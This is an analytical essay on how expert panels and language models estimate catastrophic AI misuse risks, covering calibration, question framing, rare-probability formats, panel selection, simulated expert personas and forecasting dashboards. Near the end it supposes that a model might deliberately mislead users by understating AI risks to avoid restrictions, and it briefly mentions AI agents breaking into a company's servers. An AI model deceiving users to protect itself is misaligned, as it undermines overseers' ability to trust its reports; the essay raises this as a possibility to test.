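IDEA panellists state how confident they are in their bounds, so analysts can rescale everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert's best guess is 30% and she is 60% confident in bounds of 20% and 40%, an analyst can get a 90% range by multiplying the distance on each side by 90/60, giving 15% to 45%. This makes her range comparable with other people's, but it doesn't correct for overconfidence. If her 60% ranges contain the truth only 30% of the time, the rescaled range is still too narrow.

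Correcting bias in an expert's ranges requires a record of her past ranges, which calibration questions can supply. Weighting experts by their performance on such questions has had mixed results in other fields, and few suitable questions exist for AI misuse.

As a substitute for questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament asked participants to predict each other's answers, on the theory that doing this well requires understanding the other side's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

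Accurate predictions of the group's median are weak evidence for the lower estimates. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is close to the median will predict it well without understanding anyone's arguments. When the median is low, those people have low estimates, and someone who estimates 32% and assumes that others are nearly as worried will predict it badly, whatever the true risk is.

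### Conditions described in detail

Panellists can give an event a higher probability when it is described in more detail, because a story makes the harm easier to imagine. But adding detail can't make an event more likely. An epidemic started by a beginner who followed a language model's advice can't be more probable than an epidemic with any human cause.

The evidence from psychology is indirect. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* discusses experiments in which people overestimated how often rare events happen. People also gave rare outcomes too much weight when making a single decision from a written description, but tended to give them too little when deciding from experience. Nobody on a misuse panel has experienced an engineered epidemic, so every estimate comes from a description.

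This bias could explain why quite different scenarios all raised the 2025 biorisk panel's median to 1.5%, but other explanations fit equally well. A direct test would describe the same condition to half of a panel in one line and to the other half in a full paragraph that adds no information relevant to the risk.

Organisers can also ask each panellist to estimate the risk if the condition does not hold, and check that this estimate is consistent with her other answers. This makes her consider both cases and exposes inconsistencies, but it won't show whether she has exaggerated the baseline and conditional estimates together.

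### Probabilities below one per cent

The biorisk panels mostly estimate probabilities below 1%, where people have little practice and the form of the question matters most. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The organisers then showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds before asking them for the risk as "1 in X". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million.

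The survey changed the answer format and added a list of probabilities at the same time. Percentages steer people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that runs to 1 in 10 million makes tiny probabilities seem normal. To separate these effects, an organiser would need four groups: percentages with and without the list, and odds with and without it. The results also can't show which answer is better, because nobody knows the true probability.

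Superforecasters work with probabilities regularly, and many experts already had a considered view, so the new format should affect both groups less than the public. But if the format shifted experts' answers even tenfold, its effect would be twice that of the evaluation result, which caused a fivefold increase in the biorisk median, from 0.3% to 1.5%. A risk ratio would be less distorted than either probability if the format shifted both by the same factor.

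The answer sheet can also make small probabilities hard to express. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale marked with both words and numbers that doctors used to estimate many probabilities quickly. The doctors were comfortable with the scale, but confirmed when asked that it left hardly any room for values very close to 0 or 1. A panellist who thinks a risk is 0.02% will mark either zero or something much higher on such a scale.

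Rounding to familiar numbers causes a similar loss. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to coarser values made them less accurate. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists finer response scales as one way to improve forecasts. A large test supports using finer scales, though it did not cover events as rare as an engineered epidemic.

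With rare events, rounding can change a risk ratio completely. Suppose that panellists write only 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%, whichever is nearest in relative terms:

| Panellist | Believes | Writes | True ratio | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2%, then 0.8% | 0.1%, then 1% | 4 | 10 |
| B | 0.25%, then 0.7% | 0.5%, then 0.5% | 2.8 | 1 |

The two hold almost the same beliefs, but A appears alarmed and B appears indifferent.

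Organisers could avoid this with a relative-risk scale, on which panellists state how many times more likely the harm becomes. They could also ask for comparisons, such as whether the epidemic is more or less likely than a listed event with known odds. The misuse panels instead gave probabilities, from which analysts calculated the ratios. To find out whether relative scales are more accurate, researchers would have to test them on rare events they can count. People may also round ratios to "twice" or "ten times".

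### Why one panel gave 21% and another 0.3%

The choice of definitions and panel can change estimates more than any of these effects. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. For weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes biological weapons, they put the chance at 21%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, one-seventieth of that figure.

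| | Saeri and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harm on that scale to rights, democracy, privacy or other areas | Death of at least 10% of humanity |
| Assumed safeguards | No new ones | No assumption |
| Form of the answer | 100 points divided among five levels of harm | A probability |
| Group figure | Mean | Median |
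| Time of survey | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 |

The difference in the first row could explain most of the gap. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues cite the difference in death tolls when explaining why forecasting tournaments gave only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

LEAP's answers show how much the definition matters. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought it 62% likely by 2050 and, if it happened at all, 25% likely to happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, fifty times the panel's 0.3%. The product of two medians is only a rough guide, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, but 15% is close to the other panel's estimate.

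The financial threshold is probably the easiest one to meet for a "catastrophe" on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. Elsewhere the institute treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe. At that rate, the $100 billion threshold corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, not a million. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

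The entry for catastrophic financial loss is also inconsistent. It describes an "economic collapse" but gives a range that starts at $100 billion, which is far too little to collapse a large economy. An expert who goes by the words will give a much lower probability than one who goes by the number. The entry also doesn't limit the loss to a single event, so an expert who adds up ordinary losses can reach the threshold without a disaster. LEAP's forecasts imply that, even if AI progress is slow, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will total more than $100 billion between 2026 and the end of 2029, though only part of that would be due to AI.

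Asking experts to divide 100 points among five levels may also have raised their estimates. An expert with no idea might spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on the worst level, close to the panel's two highest figures of 21.5% and 21%. The experts weren't simply doing this, because their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5 on the five-point scale, and an even spread gives 3. Still, the format makes it awkward to give an answer as low as 0.3%.

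Using the mean also raises the figure. If three-quarters of the experts had given 5% and the rest 69%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the median may well be lower than the published mean.

The assumption about safeguards matters less. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. LEAP's panel gave the lower figure even though it answered half a year later, after further AI progress, which would be expected to raise its estimate.

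Even with a fixed definition, panels give different estimates. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.01% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. LEAP's experts gave an estimate thirty times as high in 2026. The gap could be due to the kind of forecaster or to four years of AI progress.

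News readers may never see the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That sounds like a forecast of mass death, but an expert could have reached 20% by thinking mainly of financial damage.

Readers also cannot combine the 24 figures into an overall probability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks overlap and the same developments would drive many of them.

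### Who joins, and what they may discuss

Saeri and colleagues recruited through invitations, referrals from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track the response for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

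Nonresponse could change the average a lot. If the one in five who answered gave an average of 21%, and the others would have given 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own area, where concern may be highest, so at most 84 people supplied the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest worries from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 27%. This suggests that specialists weren't alone in their concern, but it supports only the ranking of these risks, not their estimated probability.

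*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel whose organisers chose its 339 experts. This avoids self-nomination but makes the result depend on the organisers' choices. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, so a different selection could change the medians noticeably. Organisers could estimate the selection bias by asking one short question of a random sample of people who declined to take part, or reduce it by reweighting the answers to match the wider field. Saeri and colleagues propose reweighting for future work but have not tried it.

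The usual way to reduce many of these biases is to have panellists write down their reasons and challenge each other's. In biology that can be dangerous, because a good argument for a high estimate may explain how to cause the harm, so the 2022 tournament had no debate on the most extreme pathogen risks. According to Williams, teams did debate less extreme questions, including attacks that kill 100,000 people, and wrote up arguments about how useful biological weapons are to states and how difficult it would be to make a sufficiently lethal virus.

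As a result, nobody can read the reasons behind the 84-fold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from pathogens. The two groups roughly agreed on the questions they had debated, but those questions also covered smaller and more familiar events, so the agreement doesn't show that debate would have closed this gap.

A panel could still discuss the parts of a bioterrorism estimate that need no technical detail, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, how often the police stop them, and whether companies screen their DNA orders. A facilitator with biosecurity training could check panellists' written reasons before circulating them and replace any hazardous passage with a neutral summary. The other panellists would have to trust the summary, and an expert whose whole case depended on the removed passage could not persuade them.

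## Can language models stand in for a human panel?

Most remedies for bias need more panellists or more of their time, and both are scarce. Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, and in the December 2025 cyber study by Murray and colleagues, experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. The full study needed thousands of estimates. To save effort, the researchers had already skipped every factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

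LLM estimators, language models prompted to give the estimates a human panellist would, did the rest of the work. The Forecasting Research Institute has since produced weekly forecasts of catastrophe that come entirely from models.

### Simulated experts in the ransomware study

Murray and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different skills. In each prompt, they gave the model one of these personas and the baseline figures for the factor, then had it break the benchmark task into actions, rate their difficulty, give a first estimate, examine the range around it and give a final estimate. They ran only one round because a second had hardly changed the quality of the estimates in early experiments. A cybersecurity expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. Someone reviewing thousands of numbers can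 catch an absurd one but will probably not notice if the whole set tends to be too low.

Only the ransomware scenario had both human and model estimates. On probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, the two differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the models' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If a model's estimate were 6% lower than the human one at each of the five steps of an attack, its probability for the whole attack would be about 27% lower. If its figures for the number of groups, attempts per group and damage per attack were each half the human figures, its expected loss would be one-eighth as large. In the full simulation, the human estimates sometimes produced an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the models' estimates did.

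The close match between the people's and the models' probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because both started from the same baselines and could not go above 100%. Any estimator that added a modest amount to each baseline would have come close to the human answers.

The humans' quantity estimates may also have been wrong. A few very high answers determined their average loss estimate, and the models' estimates resembled those of the more conservative experts, so the gap might be much smaller if the researchers compared medians. The comparison shows that using models instead of humans can change the answer tenfold, but it can't show which estimates are more accurate because nobody knows the true figures. The researchers warn that their model-based totals may be systematically too low.

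The five personas also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could be real agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. A lack of diversity is more likely, because all five share one model's training. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports a similar problem described by Forecasting Research Institute staff, who said that a model told to adopt the views of people who expect rapid AI progress gives higher estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply. A persona may likewise change the estimate without adding any knowledge. Five personas might never have disagreed the way the two groups in the malware pilot did.

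The models were also sometimes inconsistent, giving lower estimates when the assumed task got harder, although the prompt specified that the hypothetical AI could solve all the easier tasks too. But the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to raise their estimates steadily and made their answers look more consistent than their judgement was.

LLM estimators make it easy to test how the presentation of a question affects estimates. An organiser can ask a model the same question hundreds of times with the tasks in a different order, or with a baseline of 10% instead of 40%, and it will not remember its earlier answers. No human panel could do this. The results would show how these changes affect the model, but people might react differently.

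### Weekly forecasts from four models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard launched on 11 September. Its forecasts come from the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with one model per family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads the sources it selects, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median.

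The main outcome is a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the medians from 10 September with those of the experts on the institute's human panel, LEAP, who answered similar questions in May and June:

| Outcome | Date | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| | by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| | by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
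| Catastrophe from any cause | by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| | by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures for 2050 are two to three times as high as the experts', and nearly all of the difference comes from AI risk. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two groups' estimates for war, natural pandemics and other familiar dangers seem to be similar.

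In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were lower than the experts', so models don't show a consistent tendency toward caution or alarm that could be corrected for. The two sets of forecasts were also made at different times. In July, between them, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Human experts might have raised their estimates too if the institute had asked them in September.

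The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. The headline figure therefore comes from three models that roughly agreed and one whose estimate was far lower.

The models' estimate also changes quickly. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, a column first published on 23 September, reported that their estimate for AI by 2050 was less than 5%, down from 6% thirteen days earlier, while the figure for all causes was still 8.5%. Two weeks of news rarely justify cutting a 24-year forecast by a sixth without changing the total, so the drop may be mostly random variation between runs. The estimate could also shift because the institute selects the top-scoring models, and new ones will replace the old. Running one old model alongside the new ones, with the same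 access to news, would help separate changes in the models from changes in the risk.

The dashboard also has conditional forecasts. Each model first forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. It then estimates the risks assuming faster or slower progress than expected. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

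That is much less than the biorisk panel's fivefold rise, but the condition is also much less surprising. A forecaster expects a score at or above her 75th percentile one time in four, so such a result can raise her risk estimate at most fourfold. If the top quarter of outcomes multiplied the risk by 1.42 on average, the other three-quarters would have to lower it by about 14% for her estimates to be consistent. The condition also concerns general ability, so it gives no information about how risk depends on skill in biology or hacking.

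For epidemics and cyber incidents, the dashboard forecasts the cumulative harm from AI-related cases. A threshold can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage, and the dashboard treats 100,000 deaths as equal to $220 billion. These forecasts therefore can't be compared directly with the biorisk panel's 0.3% estimate for a single epidemic with 100,000 deaths in one year. For cyber incidents, the result could depend on which cases count as AI-related. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so ordinary crime could reach $220 billion without any disaster if enough of it counted.

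### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about real events. Some questions are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events such as elections.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above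 the superforecasters' median on the prediction-platform questions.

"Indistinguishable" means the test found no clear difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so equally good forecasters would often show a gap at least that large by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, which makes a real human lead harder to rule out. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. It plans to collect new predictions this autumn.

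Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment also cites the quarterly contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters have beaten the AI systems every time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best humans were still slightly ahead and would lose their lead within about six months.

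The leading systems also differ from the four models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Cassi's software divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that good software of this type gave about the same gain as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The Outlook's models search for information themselves, but the parity result doesn't show how accurate they are.

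### From interest rates to epidemics

Even if language models matched human forecasters on ForecastBench, that would reveal little about how well they forecast rare catastrophes, because a tenfold error in a very small probability barely changes the Brier score. The questions are also mostly short-term, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in March 2026 that the resolved ones were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

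A known bias could matter much more for rare events. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They correct for this by pushing the final probabilities towards 0 or 1. A simple way to do so is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which I will call k:

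corrected log-odds = k × original log-odds

With k = 1.5, an estimate of 30% becomes about 22%, but 0.3% becomes about 0.017%, which is 18 times lower. An estimate of 1.5% becomes about 0.19%, so the ratio between the 1.5% and 0.3% estimates rises from 5 to about 11. A correction tuned on everyday questions could therefore change both the estimated level of a catastrophic risk and how much AI appears to affect it. Too few catastrophes have occurred to show whether the corrected estimates are better.

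Human forecasters have the same problem. Harford sees an advantage in the dashboard's smaller thresholds, because people can observe smaller losses of money and life, which may provide information about larger ones. But this will help much more with cybercrime than with epidemics.

Misuse estimates also require conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested models on these about a year earlier and found them significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the format. Staff thought that models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using a computer strategy game in which researchers can replay the same position with one thing changed to see its effect.

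### Repeating what people have already written

A model that searches the web can find the Forecasting Research Institute's published figures of 0.3% and 1.5% for an epidemic. If it gives 0.3%, it may be repeating the panel's answer, so the agreement is not evidence that the panel was right.

There is good evidence that models copy market prices when they can. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the market price it was given. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Copying the price is a good strategy for anyone on these questions, which may partly explain the parity between models and human forecasters, but there is no such price for the risk of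 an engineered epidemic.

Models can do more than repeat human estimates, however. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. In the ransomware study, the models could not have copied the human experts' answers, because nobody had published them yet. The dashboard's 6% for AI by 2050 is not a copy of the experts' 2%, though it may draw on other published estimates.

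An organiser could measure how much a study's figures influence a model's estimate by altering them. If the model gives 0.3% after reading the real study and 3% after reading a copy with every number multiplied by ten, its estimate depends almost entirely on the figures it read.

### Similar models and their own risks

Several models that agree may simply share a mistake. If the errors of n estimators have an average correlation of r, then averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as this number of independent estimators would:

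effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, five personas give about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. At 0.5, four models give as much as 1.6 experts, and even a thousand would give no more than two. Nobody has measured these correlations for misuse estimates, and doing so would require known answers. But the dashboard's four models come from two developers, and all learned from much the same public writing. Adding models from other companies would help a little, though probably less than adding people with different knowledge.

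Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, an error that bears directly on AI risk. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, at only 5% for the year. This error matters less when the question specifies what the AI can do, as in the biorisk and cyber studies, but the models' weakness on conditional questions matters more in those cases.

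A further objection is that these models are estimating the danger from systems like themselves. The developers who train them have a commercial interest in low estimates, and a model deliberately misleading its users would have a reason to understate risks that might lead people to restrict it. The dashboard's figures show no sign of this so far, since the models' estimates are well above the experts' for AI risk and about the same as the experts' for the other risks. The high AI figure doesn't prove that the models are unbiased, because it may reflect a great deal of alarming writing about AI in their training data. Organisers could ask each model otherwise identical questions about its own developer's systems and a rival's. They could also have people answer a sample of the dashboard's questions every few months, before seeing the models' figures.

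## Which evaluation results move an estimate enough to matter for a decision?

An organiser can ask people or language models for estimates based on many more evaluation results than anyone has the resources to test for. The tests to run first are those whose results could change what a government or a developer does. The table lists the shifts in the human panels' estimates, with odds ratios (conditional odds divided by baseline odds).

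| Panel and assumed result | Baseline | Conditional | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts: a model matches the top virology team on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Biorisk experts: AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Biorisk experts: the same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Trial forecasters: 5% succeed with models in a repeat trial | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
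| Trial forecasters: 25% succeed with models, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Trial forecasters: 50% succeed with models | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Cyber pilot: a model solves the 7-minute task | 25% | 28% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Cyber pilot: a model solves the 5.5-hour task | 25% | 58% | 2.3 | 4.1 |

For rare events, the probability ratio and the odds ratio are almost the same. They differ in the cyber pilot because its 25% baseline leaves the probability much less room to rise. Measured by odds, the hardest hacking task moved the security experts' estimates about as much as the influenza condition moved the biologists' estimates.

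If the baseline is a forecast, then by Bayes' rule the odds ratio is also how many times more likely the evaluation result is in a world where the harm later happens than in one where it doesn't. A panellist with the median VCT answers therefore believes that a model is five times as likely to match the virologists by early 2026 if an epidemic is coming in 2028 than if one isn't. Some people who would readily estimate 1.5% might hesitate to agree with that statement. The cyber baseline describes criminals without a language model, so its odds ratios can't be read this way.

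The rows still can't be ranked against each other, because the two biology panels defined the outbreak differently and the cyber experts estimated only one step of one attack. The biology rows are medians of dozens of answers, while the cyber rows average the estimates of seven people and then five. If we instead use the 0.2% from Parry and colleagues' second survey as the trial forecasters' baseline, the ratios for the two successful trials are 3.5 and 6.5.

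The table also leaves out how likely each result was. A result that would double the estimate and could arrive next year is more useful for planning than one that would raise it fivefold but that nobody expects to see.

### Plausible results and large shifts

A result is worth seeking if it has a real chance of occurring and would shift the estimate if it did. One simple measure combines the two:

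expected shift = P(E) × |P(H | E) − P(H)| + P(not E) × |P(H | not E) − P(H)|

The formula counts only the size of each shift, because a consistent forecaster's upward and downward shifts cancel out on average. For example, if a forecaster has a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional estimate of 1.5%, and gives the condition a 5% chance, the possible rise and the possible fall each contribute 0.06 percentage points, so the expected shift is 0.12 points. If she gives the condition a 20% chance, the expected shift is 0.48 points.

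McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a more sophisticated measure, which they call value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(E) × D(P(H | E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H | not E), P(H))

D(a, b) = a × ln(a / b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it gives the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score when she moves from b to a, if a is right. A forecaster who starts very close to 0 or 1 can't gain much from any answer, so the researchers divide VOI by its largest possible value, which is what she would gain by learning outright whether the harm will happen:

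largest possible VOI = −P(H) × ln P(H) − (1 − P(H)) × ln(1 − P(H))

The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. For the forecaster who moves from 0.3% to 1.5%, it depends heavily on how likely she thinks the condition is:

| Chance of the condition | Expected shift, in percentage points | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 3.3% |
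| 10% | 0.24 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 24% |

The last row is the limit set by the law of total probability, which few forecasters would reach.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the biorisk study reports when the experts expected each ability to arrive but not how likely they thought it was to arrive by early 2026, so readers can't tell which row of this table applies. In a similar omission, McCaslin and colleagues asked for the conditional estimate but not for the chance of the condition, and they later wrote that they should have asked for both.

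Both measures also rely on the forecaster to judge what is plausible. Most of the biorisk experts would have seen little value in running the VCT in 2025, yet o3 matched the best team that year. The trial forecasters may be making the same mistake. Their median forecast for a 2026 repeat is 7% success. A forecaster who gives a 25% result a 2% chance expects it to shift her estimate by only 0.016 points, a tenth of the 0.16 points she would expect if she gave it a 20% chance. Organisers should therefore ask people who test models, as well as the panel, how likely each result is.

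### Finding informative questions

The conditional-trees study covered human extinction caused by AI before 2100, so its numbers don't carry over to misuse, but its method could. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the risk of extinction, then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise their estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for settling them, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

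Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause extinction, spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings, and others from colleagues familiar with the experts' views, to choose questions for a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. They compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts each rated a few randomly chosen questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

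| Event | Chance (superforecasters) | Risk ratio (superforecasters) | Uncertainty removed (superforecasters) | Uncertainty removed (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
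| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a Turing test set for a long-running bet | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

An AI passing the Turing test is likely but would barely change the superforecasters' estimates. The pathogen question is the closest to a misuse evaluation, because it describes conditions that would make harm possible regardless of anyone's motives. It was also the question that the superforecasters most agreed was informative. But the experts' average risk ratio for it was 0.8, so on average they would become slightly less worried.

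The two highest scores depend on a few strong opinions. One superforecaster gave the second event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. On these answers, half of the extinction risk she sees comes from worlds where that event happens, and the formula gives a share of 25%. The other seven forecasters' shares averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

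McCaslin and colleagues' main finding was that their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The comparison favours their interview-based questions, however, because the researchers had screened these for informativeness, partly with the same eight superforecasters, and had chosen the others for popularity. They also included two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of their own set. Those scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular questions, which ranged from 0% to 0.28%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the screening, which an organiser could do without 24 interviews. A misuse panel could spend a minute on each of 50 possible evaluation results and the rest of its time on the best five.

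Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk for every combination of four top questions. Their average estimate would rise 10.7-fold if all four events happened, while multiplying the four separate risk ratios gives an increase of more than 1,400-fold. This is another reason not to multiply the biorisk panel's thirteen answers together.

By then the superforecasters' average baseline had also risen, from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them had changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or thinking through scenarios, may explain this. In a panel this small, asking again can change the average almost as much as some evaluation results do.

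### When a shift changes a decision

A large shift in an estimate has no practical value if it wouldn't change anyone's decision. Suppose a government is considering safeguards that would prevent two-thirds of the risk of an epidemic. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency management agency, so the loss from 100,000 deaths would be about $875 billion. The safeguards would prevent an expected loss of about $1.75 billion a year if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and about $8.75 billion if it is 1.5%.

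If the safeguards cost $3 billion a year, they are worth buying only if the risk is above about 0.5%. The VCT result would change that decision, and so would a repeat trial in which 25% or 50% succeeded, but not one in which 5% did. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, learning whether it holds is worth 5% of the $5.75 billion net gain, or about $290 million a year. If the safeguards cost $1 billion, the government should buy them whatever the test finds, and if they cost $10 billion, even the VCT result doesn't justify them.

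The assumed death toll matters as much as the test result. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of about $44 billion a year even at 0.3%. The $3 billion programme is then clearly worth buying, so the evaluation can't change the decision, even though the risk ratio is still 5.

### Documented uses

In a report published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti uses elicited estimates to argue about a developer's own threshold. He combined a forecasting survey with case studies, interviews and comparisons with other rare events. To estimate how many people would attempt an attack, he relied more on the comparisons than on the survey. He gave little weight to the survey answers on one question about whether an attack could grow into an epidemic, because they fell into two clusters and some respondents seemed to have misunderstood the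 question.

Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed his model, spending about five hours each. They read his reasoning first, which he acknowledges gave them more information but also anchored them to his figures.

He concludes that AI systems that reached his thresholds would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he puts at $100 billion. The reviewers' answers don't clearly support that:

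| Whose estimates | Expected deaths a year, before and after | Added loss at $8.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 to 14,000 | $105 billion |
| All eleven reviewers (medians) | 2,000 to 8,000 | $53 billion |
| The six experts alone (medians) | 5,000 to 7,000 | $18 billion |

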